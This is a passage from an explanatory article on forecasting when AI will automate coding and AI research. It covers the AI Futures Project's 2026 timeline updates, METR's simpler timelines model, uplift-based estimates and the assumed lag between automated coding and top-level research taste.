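The dates then moved earlier because of faster progress, which the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes to METR's revised tests and to strong results from new models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That reduction removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate.

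Nobody can measure whether the requirement should be one year or three, and the model is even more sensitive to the shape of the trend. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that a single parameter, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, can move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR suggested that even rough estimates of uplift would give much narrower intervals.

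The AI Futures Project published another update on 16 August 2026 that added forecasts based on revenue and on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up coding. In the simplest version, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coding twice as fast, that the excess doubled every five months and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. On those estimates, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, until spring 2028.

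This forecast is better posed than the sum of gaps because the current level and the target are in the same units. But the current level is uncertain. An Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4, while METR's trial data suggested 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low. If the true figure were 1.2 and the excess still doubled every five months, the automated coder would arrive almost a year later, in early 2029.

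### Coding and research taste

An automated coder can run experiments but may be poor at deciding which ones are worth running. In the successor model, this judgement is a separate skill called *research taste*, which includes setting research directions and learning from the results. Coding is the leading skill and research taste is the lagging one. Research taste catches up when AI matches the best human researcher's taste, at which point all human AI researchers are considered obsolete in the model.

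The lag depends on three assumptions, including how good AI's taste is when coding is automated and how quickly that taste improves as AI development continues. In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first superhuman coder to have taste at least as good as that of the median researcher at a leading company. The team had little direct evidence of how quickly taste improves, so they estimated it from how fast AI had moved from ordinary to top human performance on other skills.

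The third assumption is how much automated coding speeds up research, which matters because the leading skill helps the lagging one improve. Automating coding will shorten the lag considerably if coding is holding researchers back, but much less if they are short of computing power for their experiments. The model assumes that this shortage becomes more severe as coding improves. It also assumes that coding and taste tend to improve quickly or slowly together, so an early date for the automated coder usually comes with a short lag.

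The team's published takeoff forecasts cover the period from the automated coder to superintelligence. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that this period would last less than a year and a 60% chance that it would last less than three years. The team expects AI to reach top human taste before superintelligence, so the lag between coding and taste should be shorter than the full period.

METR's simpler model does not separate the two skills, and recent evidence raises some doubt about their order. In the August update, Brendan Halstead, who also works on the model, mentioned preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on a test of research taste. The test was unpublished and used only tasks with checkable answers, which may be the easiest part of the skill. Lifland still raised his estimate of how fast taste improves, and Halstead took the result as a sign that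 human-level coding might be nearer too.
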